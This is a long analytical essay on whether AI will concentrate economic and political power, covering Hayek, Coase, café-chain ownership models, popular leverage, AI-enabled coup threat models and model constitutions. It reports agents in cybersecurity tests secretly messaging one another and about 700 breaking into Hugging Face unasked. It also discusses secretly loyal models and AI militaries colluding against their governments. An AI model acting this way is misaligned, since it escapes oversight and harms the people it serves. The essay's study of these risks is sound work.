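During the 1930s, some socialist economists argued that a planning board with enough information could run an entire economy efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever have that information. He accepted that a committee of experts might master scientific knowledge. But he argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. By the time a report reaches the capital, the ship may have left. Statistics don't solve the problem, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in place and quality.

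Hayek concluded that a planner has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn most of what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate work through prices. Inside a firm, people move between departments because a manager tells them to, not because prices have changed. Coase explained that using a market costs something, since people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, and a firm saves much of this cost. He then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that as a firm grows, each extra task costs more to manage and managers make more mistakes. A firm stops expanding when doing one more thing itself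 costs as much as paying someone else to do it.

Together, these limits mean that a ruler or monopolist who takes over every farm and workshop will usually run them worse than their owners did. Independent owners therefore keep something that a ruler needs, as Valencia's farmers did with their knowledge of the canals. This protection is far from complete, since a government can accept worse results, as the Soviet Union did for decades. It doesn't depend on honest judges or a well-written constitution, but it could disappear without anyone voting to remove it.

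### A headquarters and two cafés

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could overturn Hayek's conclusion. They are writing about transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café needs premises and knowledge of its neighbourhood, and neither is any use without the other. The model has three steps:

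1. The three parties agree on who owns what.
2. Each puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what people nearby like to eat.
3. They run the business together and share the proceeds.

They share according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, and after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth. In the remaining half she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because in the model the managers can't do business with each other without headquarters.

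Ownership makes no difference when all three are present. Otherwise, its effect depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is how many times more valuable the manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just hers. Local autonomy, *α*, is the share of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour spent learning about the neighbourhood adds $1 when she and headquarters run only her café, and that *λ* is 2 and *α* is 0.2. The same hour adds $2 if headquarters can direct both cafés, and 20 cents if she works alone. With these invented figures, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is:

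| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays in the managers' heads | 17 cents | 27 cents |
| AI can copy the knowledge | 33 cents | 27 cents |

Everyone in the business keeps only part of what their effort produces, so they tend to work too little. The best arrangement gives them the strongest reasons to do more. As long as knowledge stays in the managers' heads, headquarters can't use the second café without the second manager, so it gains no bargaining power from owning the premises. The managers work harder if they own the cafés, and headquarters works just as hard whoever owns them. Hayek's conclusion therefore holds, however valuable coordination might be.

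If AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the cafés. Her reward for the hour is now *λ*/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns her café. Central ownership is better for the business as a whole whenever

*λ > 1 + 3α*

With *α* at 0.2, the multiplier has to exceed 1.6, so a multiplier of 2 is enough. If she could earn half as much alone, it would have to exceed 2.5, and 2 would not be enough. Centralising might still be worthwhile in that case, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything.

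The 33 cents doesn't include everything the manager has lost. When she owned her café, she could walk away and still earn a living from it. Once headquarters has both the premises and a copy of what she knew, she would leave with nothing.

The model is narrower than Hayek's argument. In it, all three parties always end up working together, so ownership affects only how hard they prepare. It leaves out the danger that headquarters will misread a neighbourhood or copy one café's mistake to all the others.

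### Knowledge and the capacity to use it

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves decisions to the centre in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into something an organisation can store and copy. Old records are digitised, systems learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts, and driving software learns from whole fleets of cars. Second, AI finds patterns that no person had noticed. Hayek's shopkeeper knew better than any distant executive what his customers wanted, but Walmart's head office can now learn much of this from its tills.

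AI also increases how much information a headquarters can handle. For a chain of *N* cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

In a chain of ten cafés, with *λ* and *α* as before, this condition favours central ownership only if headquarters can follow at least seven. The multiplier would have to be about 2.07 if headquarters could follow only six, but 1.25 would be enough if it could follow all ten. Better AI can therefore make the condition favour central ownership by increasing the number of cafés headquarters can follow, even if it reveals nothing new about any café.

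Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will remain hard to copy for a while. AI trained on past cases does worst on rare ones, which in medicine are often the most dangerous. Physical distance also delays communication, since a signal takes at least four minutes to travel to Mars and back. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

### Cookies and supermarkets

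If they are right, the average firm should get larger, a few firms should take more of each industry's sales and local managers should decide less. Their clearest evidence on managers comes from Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s. Headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers decided what each store would stock.

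Their figures on concentration are mostly American:

- The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.
- Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017.
- Across private industry, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.
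- The ten largest companies made up about 38 per cent of the stock market's value by 2025, double their share in 2010.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, so it is mainly evidence that earlier information technology favoured large firms. Even that link is uncertain, because mergers and cheap imports also helped large retailers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger, but mostly in sales rather than staff. Such a firm can come to dominate a market while employing fewer people who might object to what it does.

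The longer history fits their prediction too. Goldman Sachs found that American corporate concentration has risen since the 1930s, and faster during waves of new technology, according to Ámbito's *Goldman Sachs lanzó una clara advertencia sobre el impacto de la inteligencia*. The bank's economists think AI could strengthen the largest companies again, because they can most easily afford the investment.

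### Copies that serve one owner

Even when managers know what is happening in every branch, employees may not want what their employer wants. They may hide mistakes, compete for promotion or protect their own departments, and managers spend much of their time dealing with this. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could remove nearly all of these problems. If every worker in a company were a copy of an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would need to monitor and bargain with its workers far less, and could grow much bigger than any human company.

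Wei Dai goes further and sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some governments might notice this and put all their country's industry under a single AGI that obeys a leader or a small group. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind, unless they had some other advantage. On this view, competition between countries could destroy pluralism within each of them.

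Copies need more than the same design for this to work. In the experiment described earlier, thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna exploited one another because each had instructions to maximise its own payoff. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a different failure from July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately during cybersecurity tests found a way to exchange messages. They came to share false beliefs about how the testers would grade them, and around 700 worked together to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though no owner had asked them to.

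Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate how good workers are at their tasks from how well they work together. In their main example, output per worker is highest when a firm has

*m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1*

members, where *c* measures how well its members coordinate. If *c* is 0.75, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. From 1 upwards there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. The numbers are only illustrative, but skill at the tasks themselves doesn't appear in the formula at all. AI that codes or writes brilliantly makes a firm more productive without making it worth expanding. It may even shrink firms, because a manager needs fewer people.

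By their account, AI agents were still poor at coordinating in autumn 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together, and the rest from single agents working for a long time. Poor coordination may explain why very capable AI had not yet produced giant firms. It also means that such firms could emerge suddenly if agents learn to work together well enough to pass the threshold.

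Copies of an AI also share its weaknesses. In the paper's example, a coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each score 1.8 alone but 5 as a team. An AI that scored 4 on both skills would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair. Human firms can survive for some time by combining skills in this way. Even when the AI is better than everyone at everything, some human specialists in the paper's model still work in small markets, where a giant firm can't sell enough to benefit from its size.

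### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Some of Hayek's defenders think that processing more information answers only part of his argument. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, distinguish collecting information from drawing it out. Computers can collect far more than a planner could in 1945, but people often don't know what they would pay for something until they see it in a shop with a price on it. Hayek made a stronger claim in 1968, that the information doesn't exist until someone makes the choice. If he was right, AI could not collect it beforehand.

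The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted to listen to music while walking.

This is a good argument for letting people try things that the data don't support. But Sony was already a large company, and a large company with AI could try thousands of new products. Independent firms matter most when the people in charge reject an idea. If Morita had failed to persuade his colleagues, a competitor could still have launched something similar, but in a fully planned economy the planner's refusal would have been final.

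The institute also argues that AI can't replace a bank manager who senses from long experience that a borrower is in trouble. This defence is weaker because, as the essay concedes, people once said the same about driving, and AI has since proved many similar predictions wrong. Thinking Machines, an AI company, nevertheless agrees with Hayek. In a July 2026 statement quoted by DBx (2026), it argued that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as a central planner, because people gain productive knowledge through their work and hold it privately.

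Even if AI can never plan a whole economy, it can still make one much more centralised. A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute essay compares an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central planner, and individual ants and cells do most of the work, but a body is far more centralised. Walmart buys and sells at market prices, but its head office in Arkansas now makes decisions that thousands of shopkeepers used to make. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) made the same point in slides for a workshop on their paper, writing that a partly decentralised AI economy could still be "vastly more centralized than today".

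Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition. His argument explains why a government shouldn't abolish prices, but it gives much less reason to expect many independent firms. Three companies could trade with one another at market prices while together employing or supplying almost everyone.

### AI in the hands of small firms

Coase noticed that an invention can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone made it easier both to manage a distant branch and to buy from a distant supplier, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. AI can likewise help a headquarters supervise its branches or help a small business do without a headquarters.

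In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Avi Goldfarb thinks they have mostly considered knowledge moving from local workers to headquarters. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is already at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while local managers often follow a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock control that only a chain could once afford. In the café model, this would raise *α*, the share of her effort's value that the owner could get alone. If *α* rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in the earlier example, central ownership would fail the test even though AI could copy everything she knew.

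Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from headquarters, but they think headquarters will still have the advantage where coordination is very valuable. An airline or a delivery network gains a great deal from central scheduling, while a café probably gains little from coordinating its menu with one across the country. AI may therefore centralise some industries and break up others.

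In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect large firms to break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software. Linking each of 100 specialised suppliers directly to every other takes 4,950 connections, but only 100 if they all follow one technical standard. Customers could then assemble a service from many small suppliers instead of buying it from one large firm, provided that checking the combined work stays cheap. Klein and Wieczorek run a company that builds tools for this kind of business, so they have a reason to hope this happens. They warn that whoever owns the standard could become a gatekeeper, which would bring back central control.

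Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to good AI, which he thinks is likely if several companies keep competing. As in the previous section's illustration, knowledge has to spread fast enough to offset the leaders' advantages.

### What firms were doing in 2025 and 2026

Early data on new businesses support Goldfarb. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares parts of China that had more AI activity before ChatGPT's release with parts that had less. Over the following two years, the areas with more AI activity gained about 410,000 extra firms, or 6 per cent of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, and fewer large firms than expected started up there. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig made predictions about average firm size and market share, which a count of new firms doesn't measure. A few large companies can take a larger share of a country's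 sales even as thousands of small ones open.

The evidence on managers is harder to interpret. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms, which cut layers of management after they adopted AI. With fewer managers, staff may decide more for themselves, or they may follow instructions from a central system, as the shops did at Mrs. Fields. The paper's own model suggests a limit to the cuts. If the decisions that always need a person take up 5 per cent of a manager's capacity for each employee, she can never supervise more than 20 people, however good the AI becomes. A company that reaches this limit can still grow by adding layers again.

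Firms' spending on AI is very unequal. Bulut Kartal's *Artificial intelligence creates new digital divide in business world* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The top 1 per cent of firms spend about $7,450 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm spends $11.38. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that this concentration among business customers has held steady even as more firms have started paying. Heavy spenders aren't always large companies, and some may be wasting their money. But *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's business users, warns that differences between firms could widen if larger ones adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better, even when all firms can buy the same models.

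Most new small firms will rent their AI from a few suppliers, so their independence depends partly on being able to change supplier. Individual customers switch readily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card payments by 174 million American consumers that the main AI companies keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. People increasingly treat the services as interchangeable, which limits what any of them can charge. A business that has built its work around one model may find switching harder. If one company's models became much better than the rest, its customers would be like Alicante's farmers, who ran their own fields but depended on a dam that the crown could seize.

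## Whether rulers will still need the cooperation of many people

Rulers have always needed people to work, pay taxes, obey, and serve as soldiers and officials. This need has given ordinary people some influence, called popular leverage, even in countries where they had no vote. Governments, like companies, could use AI to replace much of their staff.

In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and their leaders declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, head of the German government. Many senior officials refused to work for him, and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he couldn't govern without these people's cooperation, and he gave up after four days.

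### From Hume's guards to automated ones

The philosopher David Hume described this weakness in 1741. He thought it surprising that a few people can govern so many, since the many are always stronger, and concluded that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Dean Ball of OpenAI quoted Hume in September 2026 in the essay that launched his team's blog. Ball was giving his own views, not the company's. His argument has four steps:

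1. A state's power rests on labour. Soldiers, police and officials do its work, and taxes on what people earn and produce pay for it.
2. These people can refuse, so rulers have to bargain with them.
3. Autonomous weapons may replace the soldiers and police, and AI may replace most of the officials. Data centres may bring in the revenue that now comes from workers.
4. Rulers would then have no need to bargain. People might still vote and have rights on paper, but they would have no way to make a ruler respect those rights.

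Ball borrows Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for such rights. He also fears a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others, so he doesn't conclude that power should be spread as widely as possible.

Ball inserts the word "popular" before "opinion" when he quotes Hume, which makes Hume sound more democratic than he was. Hume thought a sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but had to win over the mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power. Every ruler has needed somebody's support, though sometimes only that of a small and well-paid guard. Ordinary people had the most leverage where governments needed mass armies and taxes from millions of workers. AI may weaken that leverage by making large numbers of people unnecessary to governments again, and could eventually replace the guard too.

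In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) applies a similar idea to American presidents. He argues that human limitations constrained past presidents even as they expanded their power, and that AI removes those constraints. The title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president should control the whole executive branch. Even if courts fully accept that theory, a president can't supervise the branch's roughly two million civilian employees, who may delay an order, leak it or resign. AI systems that decided permit applications and checked tax returns could apply a new order everywhere on the same day.

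Some of this resistance doesn't deserve protection, because officials also obstruct policies that a president won an election by promising, and voters may be glad to see those officials go. But replacing officials with AI would remove both those who delay popular reforms and those who refuse to open tax investigations into the president's opponents.

### Sudden seizure

People could lose their leverage suddenly if someone used AI to take power by force or fraud. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three developments that would make this easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person or group. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain an advantage in strategy, persuasion or hacking.

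All three reduce the number of people who have to agree. Kapp needed railway workers and bank officials, but a ruler with enough capable AI could use it to replace workers who went on strike. Many dictators have fallen because their own generals turned against them, but Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could later replace even the people who had helped, and so wouldn't have to fear them.

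Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges, and armed forces will probably be cautious about weapons that act without people. The article raises the concern that a war or an arms race would make governments less careful. Someone who took over one government would still be far from controlling the world, since no country produces more than about a quarter of the world's output.

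### Slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence gradually, without a coup to resist. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. Competition gives each company and government a reason to replace people with AI, and every replacement slightly weakens the pressure to serve the people who remain. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a company that earns more by automating can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour automation.

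80,000 Hours points out that elected governments currently benefit financially when their citizens are happy and healthy, because they then produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less reason to look after its citizens and more reason to please the companies.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of what might happen when rulers depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil, charges its citizens no income tax and gives many of them secure public jobs. Foreigners, who can't vote, do most of the work in private companies. In 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis stayed fairly prosperous but had little leverage to bring the parliament back.

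Norway also has a lot of oil and remains one of the world's most secure democracies. It was already democratic when it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are already strong. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do nearly all its work, so neither country shows what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

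Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described a comfortable version of this future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, Americans keep voting, and whoever offers them the most attractive material benefits wins. Americans are getting richer, so few complain. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. This resembles the mild despotism that Tocqueville feared, except that his citizens still had to work.

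### A 23 per cent chance of control by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, written under the name nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, also published this paper.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Solving alignment would remove the danger of AI acting against those people's intentions, but increase the danger of concentrated power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that AI that obeys its operators "lends immense power to those controlling it".

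The figure is lower for anyone who doubts these assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence this century is 80 per cent likely, and that alignment would then have a 60 per cent chance of being solved, would put the overall chance of reaching this outcome with aligned AI at about 11 per cent. They would also have to consider what AI might do if nobody solved alignment.

nonplus divides the 23 per cent among several routes, and most of it involves a head of government. These are the most important:

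- **An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.** This is one of the two largest routes. An autocrat has already weakened the courts, press and opposition at home, so the main obstacle is other countries, which have their own AI and armed forces.
- **A democratic head of government joins with a leading AI company.** This is the other large route. The two would have to get past the legislature, the courts, officials, soldiers and rival companies.
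- **The leader of an AI company takes control without a head of government.** Routes of this kind add up to about 8 per cent. The company would have to get past its own government.

If the routes don't overlap, these totals leave between 12 and 15 percentage points for those involving a head of government.

The company routes are less likely because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, and no company could do anything comparable to a government. But 8 per cent may be too low. Parliament left the East India Company in charge of Bengal for decades, partly because it lacked information and partly because it needed the money. A government that depended on one company's AI to understand what was happening might have both problems.

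The government's strength also makes the other routes more likely. A president who can shut down an AI company can threaten to do so to win its cooperation, and the company's leaders may much prefer an alliance to a fight. Giving the president more control over AI to prevent a company from taking over could therefore increase the larger risk.

nonplus gives wide ranges for these figures and says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can show whether someone's guesses are consistent, but it can't make them much more accurate. Small changes in the guesses can have a large effect. If a route has four stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, the whole route has a 13 per cent chance. Raising each stage to 70 per cent nearly doubles the total, to 24 per cent.

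The threshold of 25 people leaves out some outcomes that would be almost as bad for everyone else. If ten countries each came under the control of ten people, 100 people would control the future. The public could lose its leverage then, as it could under a smaller group, but this outcome wouldn't count towards the 23 per cent. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a broader test, which is whether AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched.

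### How much of the work AI would have to do

The argument about leverage may seem to need AI that can do every job, and researchers disagree widely about when that will happen. 80,000 Hours reports that, in a 2023 survey, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that neither date is very reliable. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI.

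Someone planning a coup would need much less than complete automation. Suppose the plan needs *n* officials to obey illegal orders, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that they all obey is 0.9*ⁿ*. With 50 officials, this is about 0.5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five officials are necessary, the chance rises to 59 per cent.

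Real officials don't decide independently, since one refusal often encourages others. A leader would also pick the most loyal people for the remaining posts, which would be fairly easy with only five to fill. AI can therefore make a coup much more likely to succeed even while nearly everyone still has a job.

The slow loss of influence depends on AI taking over a larger share of the economy. A government that gets half its revenue from AI companies still needs other taxpayers for the rest, and would lose that revenue if it ruined them. It may also need nurses and builders long after it stops needing clerks. Workers whom AI can't replace might gain leverage, because the rest of the economy would depend on them. For example, the electricians who keep a country's data centres running could do more damage by striking than a hundred thousand clerks could.

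But there may not be many such workers, and a government could pay them well, watch them closely or give them privileges they wouldn't want to lose. They might then resemble Hume's mamluks more than the Welsh miners. A small group can share in a ruler's power without asking for anything on behalf of the public.

### The owners of chips, electricity and models

A government that relies on AI also needs somebody to supply it, so the owners of the technology might acquire some of the leverage that workers lose. How much they could do with it depends partly on how quickly a refusal would take effect:

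- **Electricity.** A data centre stops when its power supply fails and its backup fuel runs out, so a power company's refusal would work almost as fast as a strike.
- **Models.** A company can cut off a model that the government reaches over the internet. It can't switch off a copy on the government's own machines, as Anthropic showed during its lawsuit.
- **Chips.** A manufacturer can stop deliveries, but the chips it has already delivered may work for years. The customer has time to find another supplier or seize a factory.

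A government can send police into a local power station, but chip suppliers are much harder to control because they are often in other countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, so even a US president would have to put pressure on foreign companies.

These owners could restrain a ruler, but they are a poor replacement for millions of workers. A ruler can make a private deal with five chief executives more easily than with a whole workforce, and the deal need not include anyone else. Suppliers whose services a government can't replace might also be tempted to seize power, as Egypt's mamluks did when they overthrew their sultan and ruled the country for more than 250 years.

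Workers also negotiate over the conditions they themselves live and work under. Miners who strike for safer pits want to be safe themselves, and many other people benefit from similar rules. An AI company's owners might resist a tax on data centres just as firmly without caring whether anyone else can vote. Ordinary people may own some of the company's shares through their pensions, but fund managers usually vote those shares. Most people would have to rely on the good will of whoever controlled the machines, unless a ruler would still gain by leaving people free to trade and own property, as some liberals argue.

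### Whether rival states restrain one another

Competition between countries could stop any one government from controlling the whole world. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that every country's military will eventually depend completely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If several countries have systems of similar quality, each can deter the rest.

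This balance could be fragile. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another when Cotra wrote in June 2026, but a short lead might grow quickly if AI began improving itself much faster. Cotra also warns that if researchers fail to solve alignment, the AI systems running two opposing militaries might cooperate against both governments.

Foreign rivals do much less to protect people from their own rulers. They once helped indirectly, because governments at war needed enormous numbers of soldiers and munitions workers. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, partly because of the war effort. A government that fights with drones and data centres has less reason to make such concessions. It may instead use the foreign threat to justify automating its army quickly and keeping the details secret.

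Rivalry may preserve a world of several great powers while freedom disappears inside each of them. For people in these countries, this is only a little better than a single world ruler. They might at least be able to escape to another country, if it let them in.

### Training AI to refuse

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could try to make it able to refuse some orders, as those people can. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. AI systems that do research should also refuse to help anyone evade security or build secret loyalties into a new model. Independent groups should test whether the models follow these rules.

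Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes a rule of this kind. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

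In some ways, AI could be better than people at refusing orders. A soldier who disobeys risks prison and may fear for his family, but a model has no family to threaten. Soldiers also have to guess what their comrades will do, whereas copies of one model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so a refusal could spread across an entire government without anyone organising it.

The same uniformity means that a single change in training could remove the refusal from every copy. A developer might make that change fairly quickly, and certainly faster than a leader could change the moral views of a whole army. The constitution asks Claude not to resist legitimate correction or retraining by Anthropic. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, but it makes the refusal depend heavily on Anthropic's honesty. The constitution also covers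 only general-access models, and Anthropic has others for specialised uses.

A ruler could choose a more obedient model instead. When Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, the Department of War soon found other suppliers. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing. A rule in one company's model therefore protects the public only while that model is much better than the alternatives, or while its competitors have similar rules. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would make it harder for one secretly loyal model to take over, but a leader could still choose only suppliers who agreed to remove their restrictions.

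Even a well-trained model may not recognise what it is helping with. Soldiers facing a peaceful crowd can see that it is peaceful, but a clerk who compiles a list of addresses may not know whether the police want to protect the people on it or arrest them. A model has the same difficulty as the clerk, and its user can lie about the purpose or give it only a small part of the work.

### Who decides what is illegitimate

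A model must be able to recognise illegitimate power to refuse to help with it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. These tests are reasonable, and they give a clear answer when a president cancels an election to stay in office.

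They are less useful when both sides claim to be following the rules. In 2019 Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be the lawful president of Venezuela, and more than 50 governments recognised Guaidó. A model asked to help either man would have faced the same kind of problem as the judges who had to decide which group was the Free Church of Scotland. If it helped neither, Maduro would probably have benefited, because he controlled the army.

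The rule could also do harm by making a model refuse to help a legitimate government. During an epidemic or an invasion, an elected leader may need to use emergency powers quickly, and a model might mistake this for a seizure of power. Voters would have good reason to object if a private company had overruled their elected government through the way it trained a model.

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, so the company currently makes the most important choices about how Claude judges legitimacy. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, once convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), a critical commentary, compares such exercises to market research, because the company decides whether to use the results. Its larger complaint is that nobody asked the public whether such AI should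 be built.

Amodei has accepted that governments should have some role. The same commentary quotes a February 2026 interview in which he suggested that representative governments might contribute to the constitution, though he wouldn't do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years to arrange.

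His worry about a single government is justified, since a rule against seizing power is of little use if the person most likely to seize it can change the rule. But the same problem arises if a company's chief executive can change it. If each developer wrote its own rules, no one would control all of them, but a ruler could buy from the developer with the weakest rules.

Military law offers a more modest approach. After Israeli border police killed dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956, a court held that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly unlawful that a black flag seems to fly over it, but don't have to settle every difficult legal question before they act. Legislatures could similarly require any AI that does government work to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as orders to falsify an election result or arrest judges to stop them from ruling. Developers could add stricter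 rules, and courts or independent auditors could check that nobody had removed the minimum requirement.

Models would still sometimes make mistakes or act on false reports. A government determined to break the law could ignore this law too, but it would at least have to do so before it had replaced everyone who might object. A law like this can't help people whose government obeys the law but stops needing them, because nobody would give an order that a model should refuse.

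## Two proposals for dividing power once AI does most of the work

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to keep power divided as AI takes over more of society's work. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that societies already have most of the institutions they need. *The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, proposes new checks and balances that treat AI systems as a power in their own right.

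### Markets and elections in the far future

Goldstein and Salib define liberalism as a market economy under a democratic government, with separation of powers and individual rights. They defend it even for a civilisation that spans many planets and is full of AI. They ask whether advanced AI, very fast growth or space settlement would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy. They don't try to describe the best future, since reasonable people disagree about it.

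The philosopher William MacAskill has warned that the first country or company to reach resources in space may keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners seldom stay dominant, and give Standard Oil and U.S. Steel as examples. They argue that hoarding a resource encourages others to invent a substitute, while selling it passes it to someone who can use it better. They add that a democracy can break up any firm that still has too much power. They therefore prefer medium-sized private holdings in space to common ownership or equal shares for everyone.

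This is a better argument about efficiency than about power. Trade moves a resource to whoever will pay the most for it, but the seller keeps the money. Standard Oil was already losing market share when the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. But the break-up made the company's founder, John D. Rockefeller, even richer, and the court could break up Standard Oil only because the company had no way to defy it.

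Goldstein and Salib base their argument about public goods on selectorate theory, a model in which leaders want to stay in power and need the support of a "winning coalition" to do so. A dictator with $1 billion to spend who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. A president with the same budget who needs 50 million voters can give each of them only $20. Roads, schools and research are a cheaper way to win that many people, because everyone can benefit from them at once. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change.

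By definition, voters belong to the winning coalition only while soldiers and officials will remove a leader who loses an election. In a podcast about the paper, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI bureaucrats and armies could let an autocrat rule without any human coalition. Under their model, such a leader would have little reason to build schools.

Their argument that democracy corrects errors depends less on what voters know. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Error correction will matter more if new technology makes policies harder to judge in advance, or if a dictator can live for centuries. Democracy also lets groups with different values compromise, and there may be more to compromise about once society includes AIs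 and people with enhanced minds.

These are good reasons to want democracy to last, but they don't show that it will.

### What Marx got wrong

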